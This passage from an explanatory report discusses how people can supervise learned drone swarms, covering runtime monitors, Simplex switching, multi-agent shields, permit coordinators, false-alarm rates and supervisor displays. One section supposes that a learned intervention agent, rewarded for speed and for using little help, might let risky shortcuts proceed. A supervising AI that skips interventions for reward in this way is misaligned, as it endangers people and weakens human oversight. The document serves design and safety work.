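Another option is for the group to slow down only when it needs a person. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied this in teams of office assistants, software agents that used a planning model to reschedule meetings and fill speaking slots. An agent can't predict when its user will answer a question, or tell whether the user has seen it, and the rest of the team has to wait in the meantime. The researchers first used a fixed rule, under which an agent either decided alone or handed over the decision and waited, but abandoned it because the results were so bad.

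The agents instead followed a plan with several steps. An agent might first try to decide for itself, then tell the others that the meeting would start late, and only then ask its user. If the user didn't answer, it might take the decision back. Postponing the meeting had a downside, but it allowed more time for a better decision. The agents ran on this system around the clock for several months, although a mistake could only result in a badly timed meeting, not the loss of an aircraft.

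The drifting drones could follow a similar plan. When the group is 600 metres from the closed area, software alerts the supervisor and halves the group's speed to 2.5 metres per second. She then has 400 / 2.5 = 160 seconds to respond before the group is 200 metres away. If she has not answered by then, the drones stop and hover, which leaves some mapping undone but keeps them out of the closed area. The team has to include the drones' stopping distance in the 200 metres, and to check that 60 drones can hover there without getting in anyone else's way.

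## Building automatic limits and monitors that act before the person can

Software makes the final decision when the drifting drones stop 200 metres short of the closed area because nobody answered an alert. A fast group needs many automatic limits like this, which a team can arrange in layers by speed. In the invented wildfire group, a shield on each drone checks every move as the drone chooses it, five times a second. A runtime monitor, software that checks behaviour during operation, looks at the whole group once a second. The supervisor is the slowest layer, at 14.5 seconds.

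The group monitor replaces the ten seconds the supervisor takes to notice, understand and decide with a wait of at most one second between checks. The two link delays and the four seconds of settling remain, so the total is still up to 5.5 seconds. That is fast enough for the drifting group but too slow for two drones five seconds from a collision, which need shields.

### A simple controller in reserve

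Engineers usually can't prove that a learned policy will always behave safely, but they may be able to prove it for a much simpler controller that only brakes and hovers. Runtime assurance combines the two. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. An unverified high-performance controller normally runs the system while a simple safe controller stands by, and a monitor applies a rule for switching between them. Engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system.

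For the hypothetical drones, suppose the safe controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared. A drone flying at 12 metres a second then needs

12² / (2 × 4) = 18 metres

to stop. It may also fly 2.4 metres before the next check, so the safe controller has to take over when an obstacle is 20.4 metres away, plus a margin for errors in position. Two drones flying straight at each other need twice that distance, so both must start braking when they are 40.8 metres apart, 1.7 seconds before they would collide. The supervisor would have needed a warning at 348 metres.

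The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. A strong tailwind lengthens the braking distance, and if only one of the two drones brakes, the other can still hit it. The arrangement does not require anyone to understand the learned policy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as constraining the learned controller's authority, so that the controller operates only while the conditions for safe behaviour are met.

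The safe controller must take over while it can still recover, so if engineers can prove recovery only from a small set of situations, the monitor has to interrupt the learned policy early and often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce these interruptions for mobile robots by keeping several safe controllers and working out during operation which situations each can handle. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults. They also point out that safety filters, which correct the learned controller's commands instead of replacing the controller, can chatter, making rapid back-and-forth corrections. A badly set switching rule could similarly make a drone brake, return to the learned policy, speed up and brake again. Handing control back only at a greater distance from the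 hazard than the one that triggered braking, say 30 metres, would prevent most of this.

All 60 drones would carry the same shield, so they would all share any mistake in it. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a layered system for engineering work, cites experience with digital controls in the nuclear industry, where the main worry about simultaneous failures is software faults shared by identical copies. The established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly notes that faults in learned components tend to be correlated, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors. If smoke blocks the learned policy's camera, a shield that uses the same camera will be blind too, but one that measures distance by radar may still work.

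### Shields that cover several agents

A braking rule protects one drone at a time. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) built shields for several learned agents at once. Their central shield receives all the agents' chosen moves before any takes effect. It passes safe combinations unchanged and changes as few agents' moves as possible in unsafe ones.

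To build the shield, engineers supply a coarse model of the environment and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually hold. A program then models safety as a game against the environment and finds every situation from which the shield can enforce the rule indefinitely. During operation, the shield allows only moves that keep the system in those situations. It therefore blocks moves that do no immediate harm but would leave no safe move later, which a simple distance check can miss.

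The researchers tested shielding on four simulated grid maps, each with two agents trying to reach their own targets. Without a shield, agents trained by a method designed to handle conflicts averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions, depending on the map. The central shield eliminated collisions, and on three maps the agents also received more reward. Raising the penalty for collisions during training worked less well. With another training method, agents on two maps learned not to pursue their targets because moving had become too risky.

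But the computation needed for a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and on these maps the team could not build one for more than two agents. They instead used factored shielding, which divides the space into blocks and gives each block its own shield. An agent at the edge of a block must request to leave one shield and join the next, and it stays where it is unless both shields accept. In two tasks with four agents, training without shields produced about 207 collisions in one and 14,419 in the other, while training with factored shields produced none in either.

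Shielding sometimes reduced the agents' performance. In the task with 14,419 collisions, they earned more reward without shields. On one of the two-agent maps, the average reward was 74 with a central shield but 38 with factored ones, partly because agents lost time changing shields. In more recent tests, reported in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), shields for agents with only partial information improved safety while maintaining or improving task performance. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) reviews several other attempts to scale up, including one that requires only some agents to use the backup policy but still depends on a central shield. Results from four simulated agents may not hold for 60 drones in smoke.

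### A limit that no drone can check alone

The five invented drones closed the helicopter corridor even though each kept within its 20-metre climbing limit. An obvious fix, having each drone count the others already in the corridor, can fail too. Suppose a drone may enter only if its neighbours' signals show fewer than two drones there. When the fire flares, all five drones detect an empty corridor in the same fifth of a second and start to climb. They close the corridor again, although each has obeyed the new rule.

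*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) analyses the smallest version of this problem. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent's shield has to guarantee safety whatever the other agent does, neither shield can allow a 1. The team then cannot use the safe combination (1, 0), which may be the best one. By the same reasoning, shields that worked separately would have to keep every drone out of the corridor, although two could safely use it.

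Their solution is a contract, a set of promises that software checks together before the agents start. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first agent's shield can let it choose 1. The agents then need no central coordination while they run. The researchers tried this on six simulated team tasks. In three, the chosen safety rule allowed no purely local shield. In one of these, two agents stand on plates to hold doors open for a third, which can go through safely only if the others have promised not to step off. In the tasks where ordinary local shields did work, contracts brought rewards closer to those of a centrally shielded team.

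The guarantee holds only for a simplified model with a finite number of situations, and only while every agent follows its contract. A gust that pushes a drone into the corridor breaks the contract unless the model includes gusts. Contracts can also change only between runs. A contract could let two named drones in the wildfire group use the corridor and bar the other 58, but the fire is unlikely to flare up under those two.

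A coordinator, software that hands out permits, would be more flexible. A drone requests a permit before it enters the corridor, and the coordinator refuses if two drones already hold permits. The request takes half a second over the invented link. Monitoring alone would not be enough, because the corridor closes within a few seconds and the group monitor may need 5.5 seconds to reopen it.

Only the rules about the corridor need this treatment:

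| Rule | What the check needs | Where it runs | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb no more than 20 metres | The drone's own altitude | Each drone | Nothing changes |
| Keep a safe distance from other drones | Distances to nearby drones | Each drone | Still works if the drone measures distance itself |
| No more than two drones in the corridor | All requests and positions near the corridor | Coordinator | Permits run out |
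| No drones in the corridor when a helicopter is coming | The helicopter's route | Coordinator | Permits run out |

The coordinator is in effect a factored shield for one block of airspace. It only has to count, so the computation doesn't grow exponentially. But unlike ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shields, a simple counter doesn't look ahead, so engineers have to check separately whether a drone that is refused a permit still has a safe way out of the heat.

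### When the coordinator loses contact

If a drone's radio fails while it is in the corridor, nobody can order it out, and a drone whose permit had no time limit could stay there indefinitely. So the coordinator in the invented case issues permits that last five seconds and renews them every second. A drone that stops receiving renewals has to leave when its permit runs out, and leaving takes up to four seconds. The coordinator waits ten seconds after the last renewal before giving the permit to another drone, which covers the five-second permit, the four-second exit, the link delay and small differences between clocks.

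Expiring permits also clear the corridor for a helicopter without anyone having to contact the drones. The coordinator stops renewing the permits, and every working drone leaves within ten seconds. The helicopter has to stay out until then. A drone with a jammed motor may still be there after that, and the coordinator can't tell whether a silent drone has left or is stuck. The pilot therefore needs to know about any drone that has not confirmed leaving.

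If the radio network splits in two, a spare coordinator may take over in one half while the original carries on in the other. Each then issues two permits, so four drones enter the corridor, with gaps of only 60 metres even if they are evenly spaced. One remedy is to give each coordinator a single permit in advance, so that the total can't exceed two. Another is to run three coordinators and allow permits only where at least two of them are in contact, since at most one half of a split network can contain two of the three. But if all three lose contact with each other, no drone gets a permit and some may burn.

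Engineers call a system "fail-closed" if it blocks actions when its checks stop working, and "fail-open" if it lets them through. Fail-closed is usually the cautious choice, but for a group it depends on which actions are blocked. Refusing new permits is cautious, while freezing every drone in place could leave three of them hovering in the corridor.

### Central, hierarchical or distributed control

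The permits put the two corridor rules under central control and leave the rest to the drones. Some engineers would centralise much more. In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) of the German Aerospace Center compare ways of controlling swarms whose failure could kill people. They favour a central command node with automatic backups and a mesh network, in which messages can take several routes. A central node can account for the needs of the whole swarm and send every member a new plan at once. It also gives the supervisor a single point of contact and makes it clearer afterwards who decided what.

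Their ratings are less one-sided than their conclusion:

| | Central | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | High | Medium | High |
| Fault tolerance | Medium, with backups | High | High |
| Predictability | High | Low | Medium |
| Ease of including people | High | Low | Low |
| Adaptability | High | Low | High |
| Robust communication | Medium, with backups | High | High |

The abstract says that central control with backups outperforms the alternatives "across all metrics", but distributed control has higher ratings for fault tolerance and communication. The ratings are also qualitative judgements drawn from earlier studies. Central control's high rating for predictability is based on the assumption that engineers can make the central software's logic reproducible. A central node running a learned policy might be no easier to predict than 60 drones each running one.

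Distributed control is most useful when communication links fail. Drones that need no instructions can keep avoiding each other when a mountain blocks the signal, whereas Waymo cars stood in the road during the San Francisco blackout while they waited for a remote answer. But a supervisor can hardly steer behaviour that emerges from dozens of local decisions. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich consider approving actions one by one "virtually impossible" in such a system, though a person can still set limits beforehand or review what happened.

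In practice the choice is less stark. The researchers suggest remedying the weaknesses of central control by, among other things, letting individual units act alone within broad instructions, which is close to a hierarchy. A hierarchy seems the better fit for the wildfire group. Each drone avoids collisions itself, one coordinator controls the corridor, and planning software assigns areas to map. If the supervisor deals mainly with the upper levels, her job seems likely to be easier than with a fully distributed swarm, although the "low" rating for hybrids implies that it is just as difficult.

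### Checking the plan instead of the movement

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a hierarchy of this sort in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*. Their robots coordinate, and a language model plans the work, but preprogrammed actions and conventional motion planners produce the movements. Rules in temporal logic set the order in which tasks may be done. For instance, robots must rescue casualties before they fight large fires. The language model proposes steps within that order, and other software assigns them to robots. In the physical version, a central server coordinated tasks between groups, a tablet managed each group, and the robots handled their own movement.

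In simulation, one operator supervised 40 robots through 41 tasks in 11 minutes. In harder comparison trials, the system completed 96% of its tasks, compared with 76% for the best alternative. In a physical test on a 16-by-14-metre model of an industrial plant, eight robots with three operators completed all eight tasks. Eighteen volunteers also planned better and faster with the system than by hand.

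In the 40-robot mission, the operator performed 140 operations on the interface, or one every 4.7 seconds. This work was useful, because removing human checks from the system cut the average number of completed tasks from 97.6 to 57.4. But that pace leaves little time to study each decision and no time to watch the whole group.

The checks also cover only the plan. Chen and colleagues say their system assumes robots will carry out each planned action reliably. A plan telling five drones to map the ridge beneath the corridor would satisfy every rule about task order, but the drones could still close the corridor by climbing away from the heat.

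### Software that takes over part of the supervisor's job

A language model can supervise a team of language-model agents because it can read the text they produce. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents one such supervisor, called SupervisorAgent. Having a model read every message would use many tokens, so simple rules check for explicit errors, repetitive behaviour and unusually long tool results. When a rule detects one of these, SupervisorAgent reviews the situation. It can let the work continue, offer advice, correct or shorten the information an agent receives, or call another agent to verify a fact.

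On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general AI assistants, the supervised team used 29.68% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) and had the same success rate of 50.91%. The token count includes those used by SupervisorAgent itself, about 15% of the total. Supervision made tasks take longer, by up to a minute and a half on average. It sometimes backfired when SupervisorAgent cut text that looked useless but that an agent needed.

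These results are about efficiency. Nobody tested whether SupervisorAgent would stop a harmful action, and its three triggers would miss a plausible falsehood that caused no error. A drone group could never wait a minute and a half, but it could use the same structure, in which checks that need little compute run all the time and trigger slower, more compute-intensive judgement when they find something.

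Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, put a layer of rules between an agent and the robot it controls. The layer checks each proposed action before it starts, watches it while it runs, and arranges a recovery if something goes wrong. People can have any of five kinds of authority over it:

- Approval-required: a person confirms the action before it starts.
- Approval-on-escalation: a person confirms only high-risk actions.
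- Interrupt-enabled: a person can pause or stop the action at any time.
- Takeover-enabled: a person can take direct control.
- Review-only: a person inspects the action afterwards.

The first puts a person in the loop, and interruption and takeover put one on the loop. Review-only leaves the person out of the loop until it is too late to change the action. Approval-on-escalation puts the person in the loop only when the software flags a case as risky, a weakness it shares with remote assistance.

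In a simulation with one robot arm on a mobile base, Qin and colleagues' layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Two other designs that check actions only beforehand did equally well, but they caught none of the violations that developed after an action had started, while the layer caught 61.3%. That figure is weak evidence of how well real monitoring would work, because the researchers gave their simulated monitor a fixed chance of noticing each violation, averaging 60%. When they varied this setting from zero to its maximum, detection rose from 0% to 96.4%. They warn that a more sensitive monitor also raises more false alarms, but they didn't measure how many. The test of human authority used random approvals, so it showed that the gate works but didn't test whether people approve the right things.

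The layer also depends on the agent requesting named actions, such as "grasp object", but the hypothetical drones' policy produces only speeds and headings, many times a second. The researchers acknowledge that rules for such policies would have to limit the movements themselves, for example through maximum speeds or a boundary on the workspace, which is what a shield does.

### Who supervises an agent that decides when to intervene

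Written rules determine when SupervisorAgent and the layer from Qin and colleagues intervene. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a second learned agent decides. The system trained a single robot arm, with no other agents involved, on five tasks such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. At each decision point, the intervention agent lets the arm's own policy continue, has software guide the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or hands control to a preprogrammed plan. It periodically withholds help for a while to test how well the policy now manages alone.

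The trained arm succeeded in 89.67% of attempts, six percentage points more than the best alternative. People controlled it for only 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 14.29% for the alternative that relied on them least. Automatic and human interventions together still took up 56.04% of the steps. In one task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as the policy improved.

A person had to be ready to take over throughout, but the 0.77% counts only the steps in which someone had control and excludes the time spent watching. If the person has to watch every step in case they need to take over in fewer than one in a hundred, the work may have become duller while still taking as long. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich note that people struggle to stay alert during long passive monitoring, and that a sudden rise in workload can then hurt their performance.

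The intervention agent's reward is another reason for someone to keep watch. The agent is rewarded for success at the task and penalised for using help and taking a long time. If a risky shortcut completes the task, the reward doesn't favour intervening unless the task's own reward penalises the risk. Penalising help is sensible on a laboratory bench, where the worst result is a failed attempt. Over a wildfire, an agent with the same reward might not stop the drones when a person would have. Withholding help to test the policy would also be a bad idea there.

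A third learned agent watching the second would itself need checking, so the chain has to end in something people can check directly. One possible approach comes from the researchers' design, where human takeover is not among the intervention agent's options, so the agent can't learn to avoid it. For the wildfire group, the supervisor's stop command and the shields should likewise work whatever a learned supervising agent does, and nothing it learns should be able to change their thresholds. A separate timer could put the drones in a fallback state if the supervising agent stops responding. Someone should also regularly review a random sample of the moments when the agent chose not to intervene, because reviewing only its interventions wouldn't show what it missed.

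### Twenty-two false alarms an hour

Every monitor that alerts a person also takes up her time. Suppose that the invented group's software checks each of the 60 drones once a second for signs of a fault, and wrongly raises an alarm in one check out of 10,000. That sounds like an excellent monitor. But the software makes 60 × 3,600 = 216,000 checks an hour, which produces

216,000 / 10,000 = 21.6 false alarms an hour,

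or about one every three minutes.

Suppose also that a real fault occurs once in ten hours and the monitor never misses one. In ten hours, the supervisor receives 216 false alarms and one real one. If she spends 30 seconds on each, she needs more than an hour and three quarters to find one fault. If the two supervisors who were already busy 75% of the time with the drones' requests shared these alarms, they would be busy 84% of the time. They would also reasonably learn to expect the next alarm to be false, since a supervisor who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99% of the time.

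Improving the monitor is a slow way to reduce false alarms. The error rate would have to fall to about one in two million checks for half of the alarms to be real. Making the monitor less sensitive would also reduce false alarms, but it would start to miss real faults, which occur only once in ten hours.

### Raising fewer and better alarms

A persistence test filters out warning signs that don't last. If the invented software raised an alarm only after three bad checks in a row, and errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm about once in 500 years. Real errors aren't independent, because smoke that causes a camera error in one second will probably cause another in the next. Suppose that 18 of the 21.6 hourly errors are isolated glitches, and the rest come from one spell of smoke an hour that lasts three or four seconds. The test removes the glitches but leaves about one false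 alarm an hour, so roughly 1 alarm in 11 is real.

This takes two seconds from the supervisor's intervention window. A strict test can also miss real faults. If each check has a 90% chance of detecting a fault, three consecutive checks will all detect it only 73% of the time. Requiring any two out of three raises that to 97% and still ignores isolated glitches.

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the robot-arm system, used a more refined persistence test. A robot arm often looks briefly as if it is failing, for example while it shifts its grip, so a single poor reading is a bad reason to intervene. The software compares recent progress with the progress it expects at each step and adds up the shortfalls, giving older ones less weight. It intervenes only when the total is high. There were 57% fewer human interventions than in a system where people decided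 when to step in, although other parts of the design also contributed.

Shields should act immediately, without waiting for a persistence test. A drone that brakes because of one false reading loses a second or two of mapping, which is much less harmful than a collision. The shield can log each event and alert the supervisor only if a drone brakes unusually often.

Grouping alarms, like grouping requests, reduces their number further, so smoke that blinds 30 drones should produce a single alarm. Grouping can hide a drone with a failing motor, so the software should separately list any drone whose other readings differ from the rest. Checking the group as a whole produces even fewer alarms. Counting the drones in the corridor, for example, needs one check a second instead of 60, and at the same error rate it would produce a false alarm about once in three hours. Twenty such measures would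 bring the total back to seven an hour, so designers should add only those they can justify.

Escalation thresholds determine how the software responds as a problem grows. In the invented group, it might only log the problem when one drone has lost sight of the ground, show a message when five have, and sound an alarm when 15 have. The response can also escalate with time. If a problem must be dealt with within 60 seconds, the team can set the time limits by working backwards from that deadline. The first supervisor has 20 seconds to respond before the alarm goes to her colleague, who needs up to 14.5 seconds to intervene. If neither has intervened after 40 seconds, the software starts moving the drones into a fallback state, which leaves them 20 seconds to reach it.

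## Showing the supervisor what the group is doing

An alarm only gets the supervisor to look at her screen. She then needs to know what the group is doing, why, what it will do next, and whether all of this is within its limits. In the timings for the invented wildfire group, she has five seconds to understand this.

Knowing what the group is doing, why, and what it will do next corresponds to human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes this model, in which a person perceives the relevant facts, combines them into an understanding of the situation, and projects what will happen soon. Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulated mission and asking the person questions about it.

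Software can help with each question, but it has less to work with when the group's behaviour is learned:

| Supervisor's question | What a scripted swarm can display | What a learned group can display |
|---|---|---|
| What is the group doing? | Positions, and the name of the behaviour that is running | Positions and speeds, with no names attached |
| Why? | The rule that applied and the reading that triggered it | The readings and the resulting move, but no rule linking them |
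| What will it do next? | The plan, or the rules run forward | Each drone's next move, unless a simulator runs the policy forward |
| Is that within limits? | Positions and plans compared with the limits | Positions compared with the limits |

The interface for Chen and colleagues' swarm shows the swarm's task rules as a diagram, which the operator can use to follow the mission. The wildfire drones' policy has no such rules to draw. This matters least for checking whether the drones are within their limits, because software can count the drones in the helicopter corridor without an explanation of why they are there.

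### Showing drones one by one or as a group

The most obvious display is a map with a dot for every drone. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared this with a display that showed only totals. Participants supervised four simulated swarms of 200 drones each, scripted to explore sites and agree on one to move to. One display drew all 800 drones, coloured by what each was doing. The other drew one icon per swarm, with a quarter each for exploring, favouring a site, committing to it and moving there. Each quarter brightened as more drones did that activity. About once a minute, participants had to answer a question about the situation.

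People who saw the dots answered 65% of the questions correctly, and people who saw the icons answered 90% correctly. The gap was widest for simple perception (59% and 92%), but the icons also helped people predict what the swarms would do (65% and 90%).

The comparison is imperfect. The two groups, of 28 people each, came from different universities and used different software. The published example questions, such as which swarms were investigating a certain site, concern totals that the icons were designed to show, and none is about a single faulty drone. Better awareness also didn't clearly lead to better decisions, since the swarms ended up with sites of about the same value (90 and 92 out of a possible 100). Roundtree and colleagues also review earlier studies with conflicting results, including one in which people who had to steer a swarm towards some places and away from others did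 worse with an abstract display.

A heat map, which colours each area by how many drones are in it, is another way to show totals. Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, showed 100 people two 35-second videos of 50 simulated drones, first as dots and then as a heat map. The heat map was preferred by 79 people for larger swarms and by 72 when time was short, but 74 preferred the dots for spotting errors in the swarm. The study did not measure whether viewers could actually find an error with either display. Ahlskog (2024) reports that an interface guided by a heat map reduced mental workload and increased trust in search-and-rescue scenarios, although more trust is an improvement only if the drones are reliable.

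A top-down view, whether it used dots or a heat map, would not show the blocked corridor in the wildfire example. The five drones climbed without moving sideways, so their dots would have stayed in place and the heat map's colours would not have changed.

Software can show a level of detail between single drones and the whole group by outlining subgroups that fly close together in the same direction and labeling each with a number and an arrow. This requires only positions and speeds, so it also works for learned groups. But a learned group may split and rejoin without a command, and the software has to redraw the outlines each time. Five drones that together block a corridor may also be split between two outlines, neither of which looks unusual.

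A supervisor probably needs to move between these levels. In *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (Patel, Xu and Pinciroli, 2019), ten people used a tablet to make small scripted robots push an object across a room. They made a median of 52 inputs when they could command only individual robots, and a median of one when they could also drag a picture of the object to its destination. But in a separate test with two objects and five robots, the second object usually didn't move until a person reassigned individual robots to it. *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface, built for the OFFSET exercises, that also combined the two levels. It had a map coloured by how recently robots had visited each area, and users could select one robot and see its camera view.

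### When more explanation means less understanding

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied how much a supervisor's screen should explain about why drones act as they do. Their drones switched between scripted states such as searching and tracking, used learned vision software to recognise people and weather, and coordinated only lightly, through an air-traffic service. Seventy-eight online workers each watched one of five 90-second recordings of a simulated search, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. Each recording froze after showing a drone's explanation of its actions, and viewers then described what was happening.

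The short explanations showed an event and the drone's response next to its icon, such as mist and flying lower. The detailed ones added a box with reasons, changes to the flight settings and frames from the drone's video. When a single drone responded correctly to a single event, everyone understood it. When two drones reported events at the same time, 64% of the online workers understood both with the short explanations, but only 48% did with the detailed ones. With 78 viewers split between five recordings, that gap is only a few people. It would not have been visible in the viewers' ratings of their own workload, which had almost equal medians (86 and 84.5).

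Viewers also tended to believe explanations that were wrong. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. Viewers got 23% of the mission's details right, compared with 62.5% for a recording in which a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experts accepted that there was a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions despite evidence against them. Their experiment can't establish that, because it had no recordings without explanations. Several viewers also complained that they could hardly make out objects in the recording with the mistaken drone. But the explanation clearly didn't protect them from the drone's mistake.

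One remedy would be to show the evidence along with the claim, so that the supervisor can see for herself what the drone took to be a person, though she will look only if she has time. When one drone reported an event, more than 80% of the online workers checked the video or wanted to, but when two did, only about 20% looked at both videos. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang advise limiting explanations to about four facts, the average number that viewers got right, and prioritizing uncertain actions and those that could endanger the mission. Their own software displayed the detailed box only when a drone's confidence was low, so, like remote assistance, it would miss mistakes made with high confidence.

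People may also get better at fixing a plan without getting better at judging it. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations for a team of four robots coordinated by a conventional planner. Twenty-two people reviewed plans that sometimes rested on wrong data, such as a robot's speed. They could propose a different assignment of robots to tasks, and the software would explain why it was impossible or how much longer it would take. People with these explanations corrected 62.7% of the errors, compared with 29.5% for people with an older kind of explanation. But afterwards they correctly judged whether the plan was free of errors only 18.2% of the time, compared with 22.7% for the other group. A supervisor mostly has to make this kind of judgement, and the participants made it with no deadline and no drones in the air.

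### Summaries of typical behaviour

These explanations relied on a scripted state or a plan. A learned policy has neither, so software has to build something readable from the policy's behaviour. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) warns that explanations alone may not reveal distributed coordination or emergent behaviour. Explaining the five climbs one at a time would have this problem, since "avoiding heat" would be a good explanation for each.

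One approach is to summarise what the team usually does. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) have engineers choose yes-or-no features, such as whether the team has rescued a victim. Software then counts how often the simulated team moves from one combination of features to another, and finds the most likely path from start to finish. For three robots on a search-and-rescue task, this gave 63 states and 577 transitions, which the software reduced to a three-column chart. The method worked with up to 19 agents, but it assumes a joint policy for the whole team.

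The wildfire drones act separately and have no shared clock to put their actions in order. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) deals with this by combining the agents' separate logs. The software makes a node for each task and draws an arrow from each task to the next one the same agent completed. A task that two agents did together links their logs. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown. The software then uses "may" in answers about them, as in "task B may need to be completed" before agents 2 and 4 can do task C.

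The researchers tested this on learned, coordinating teams of up to nine agents in four simulated grid worlds. The software summarised 100 runs in less than a second. Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly using the summaries, compared with 3.1 using a separate chart for each agent. In a second study, 21 people predicted the team's behaviour better from the software's answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions than from answers that ignored uncertainty. These participants filled in surveys while no mission was running.

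Boggess and colleagues prove that each diagram contains every agent's tasks in the order in which that agent did them. The proof covers a single completed run, so it doesn't guarantee that the diagram matches what the policy would do in other circumstances. There isn't always a typical run to show, either. In the largest search-and-rescue test, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. In a warehouse with four robots, the conditions behind the answers to "when" questions included 153 uncertain ones and no certain ones. The method also records only completed tasks. A drone that climbs to escape heat hasn't completed a task, so the blocked corridor would be missing from the diagram.

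### Simpler copies of the policy

Another way to answer "why" is to train a simpler model to imitate the policy. The usual choice is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree learned from 100,000 recorded pairs of a situation and the neural network's choice of action. A tree limited to 15 questions in a row had about 1,800 questions in total, and one limited to 20 had about 4,200. A computer can follow a path of 15 questions far faster than a drone chooses a move. A person could read one drone's path after a flight, but not the paths of 60 drones during it.

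The tree's explanation is only as good as its imitation. The researchers measure fidelity as the share of 20,000 fresh situations in which the tree and the network choose the same action. For a group, even high fidelity can be misleading. Suppose that the hypothetical drones' trees each match the policy 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all 60 trees are right at a given step is

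0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05, or about one in 20.

Even at 99% each, it would be only about 55%. An average also doesn't show where the errors are. The trees could be right about nearly every moment of level flight and wrong about most climbs.

A simple model's good performance is not evidence that it faithfully represents the policy it imitates. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports that, in tests on single-agent video games, one decision tree outscored the policy it was imitating although it chose the same action only 54.7% of the time. Another simple model chose the same action as its original policy 82.9% of the time but played badly. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) bases its explanations on the path through such a tree, which it describes as the rules an agent "may" have reasoned with. If a language model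 turns that path into fluent prose, a busy supervisor could easily overlook this uncertainty.

Trees seem more useful to engineers before a flight. In the 2026 study, 18% of the questions in the trees were about the distance to the nearest target and 12% were about the number of agents in contact. If the wildfire drones' trees often tested whether a neighbour was climbing, that could alert engineers to the drones' habit of rising in rows, and the engineers could then check for it by running the real policy in the simulator.

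### Running the policy forward

To predict what the group will do next, software can copy the current situation into a simulator and run the group's real policy there. Walker and colleagues' predictive display made up for much of a 20-second delay, but its swarm was scripted and therefore easier to predict. With a learned group and an unpredictable fire, the software has to run many forecasts with different winds and flare-ups.

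Suppose that it simulates 200 versions of the next 30 seconds for the invented group. With 60 drones choosing five times a second, that takes

200 × 30 × 60 × 5 = 1.8 million choices.

The calculations would take half an hour if the computer ran them one after another at a millisecond each, the fastest time in Zhou and colleagues' tests. To finish in two seconds, it has to run 900 at a time, which is realistic for a small network on a graphics processor but perhaps not on a laptop in a fire truck.

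The supervisor can't look at 200 forecasts, so the software has to condense them. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) describes a method that groups simulated futures into a small tree, with estimates of what is likely to happen at each branch. In a simple grid world, the trees stayed close to the original policy even though they left out some possible actions. The method was not designed for groups of agents. For the corridor, a single number might be enough, such as "blocked in 24 of 200 forecasts". The software could show it before the fire flares, while there is still time to move some drones off the ridge.

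A forecast of this kind represents the policy accurately because it uses the policy itself, but its simulation of the world may be wrong. If the simulated fire never flares under the ridge, all 200 forecasts will show an open corridor, and the supervisor will be more confident in the corridor than she was before. The software should keep checking its old forecasts against what happened and display how far off they have been over the last few minutes.

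### Spotting unusual joint behaviour

Software can also compare the group's current behavior with its past behavior, without trying to explain either. Engineers record a few measures of the whole group, such as its spread and average height, over many normal flights and note how these vary together. During a later flight, the software looks for combinations of values that were rare in those records.

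With two measures, let u and v be their distances from their usual values, in standard deviations (a unit of normal variation), and let r be the correlation between them. A common score for how unusual the combination is, known as the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

(u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²).

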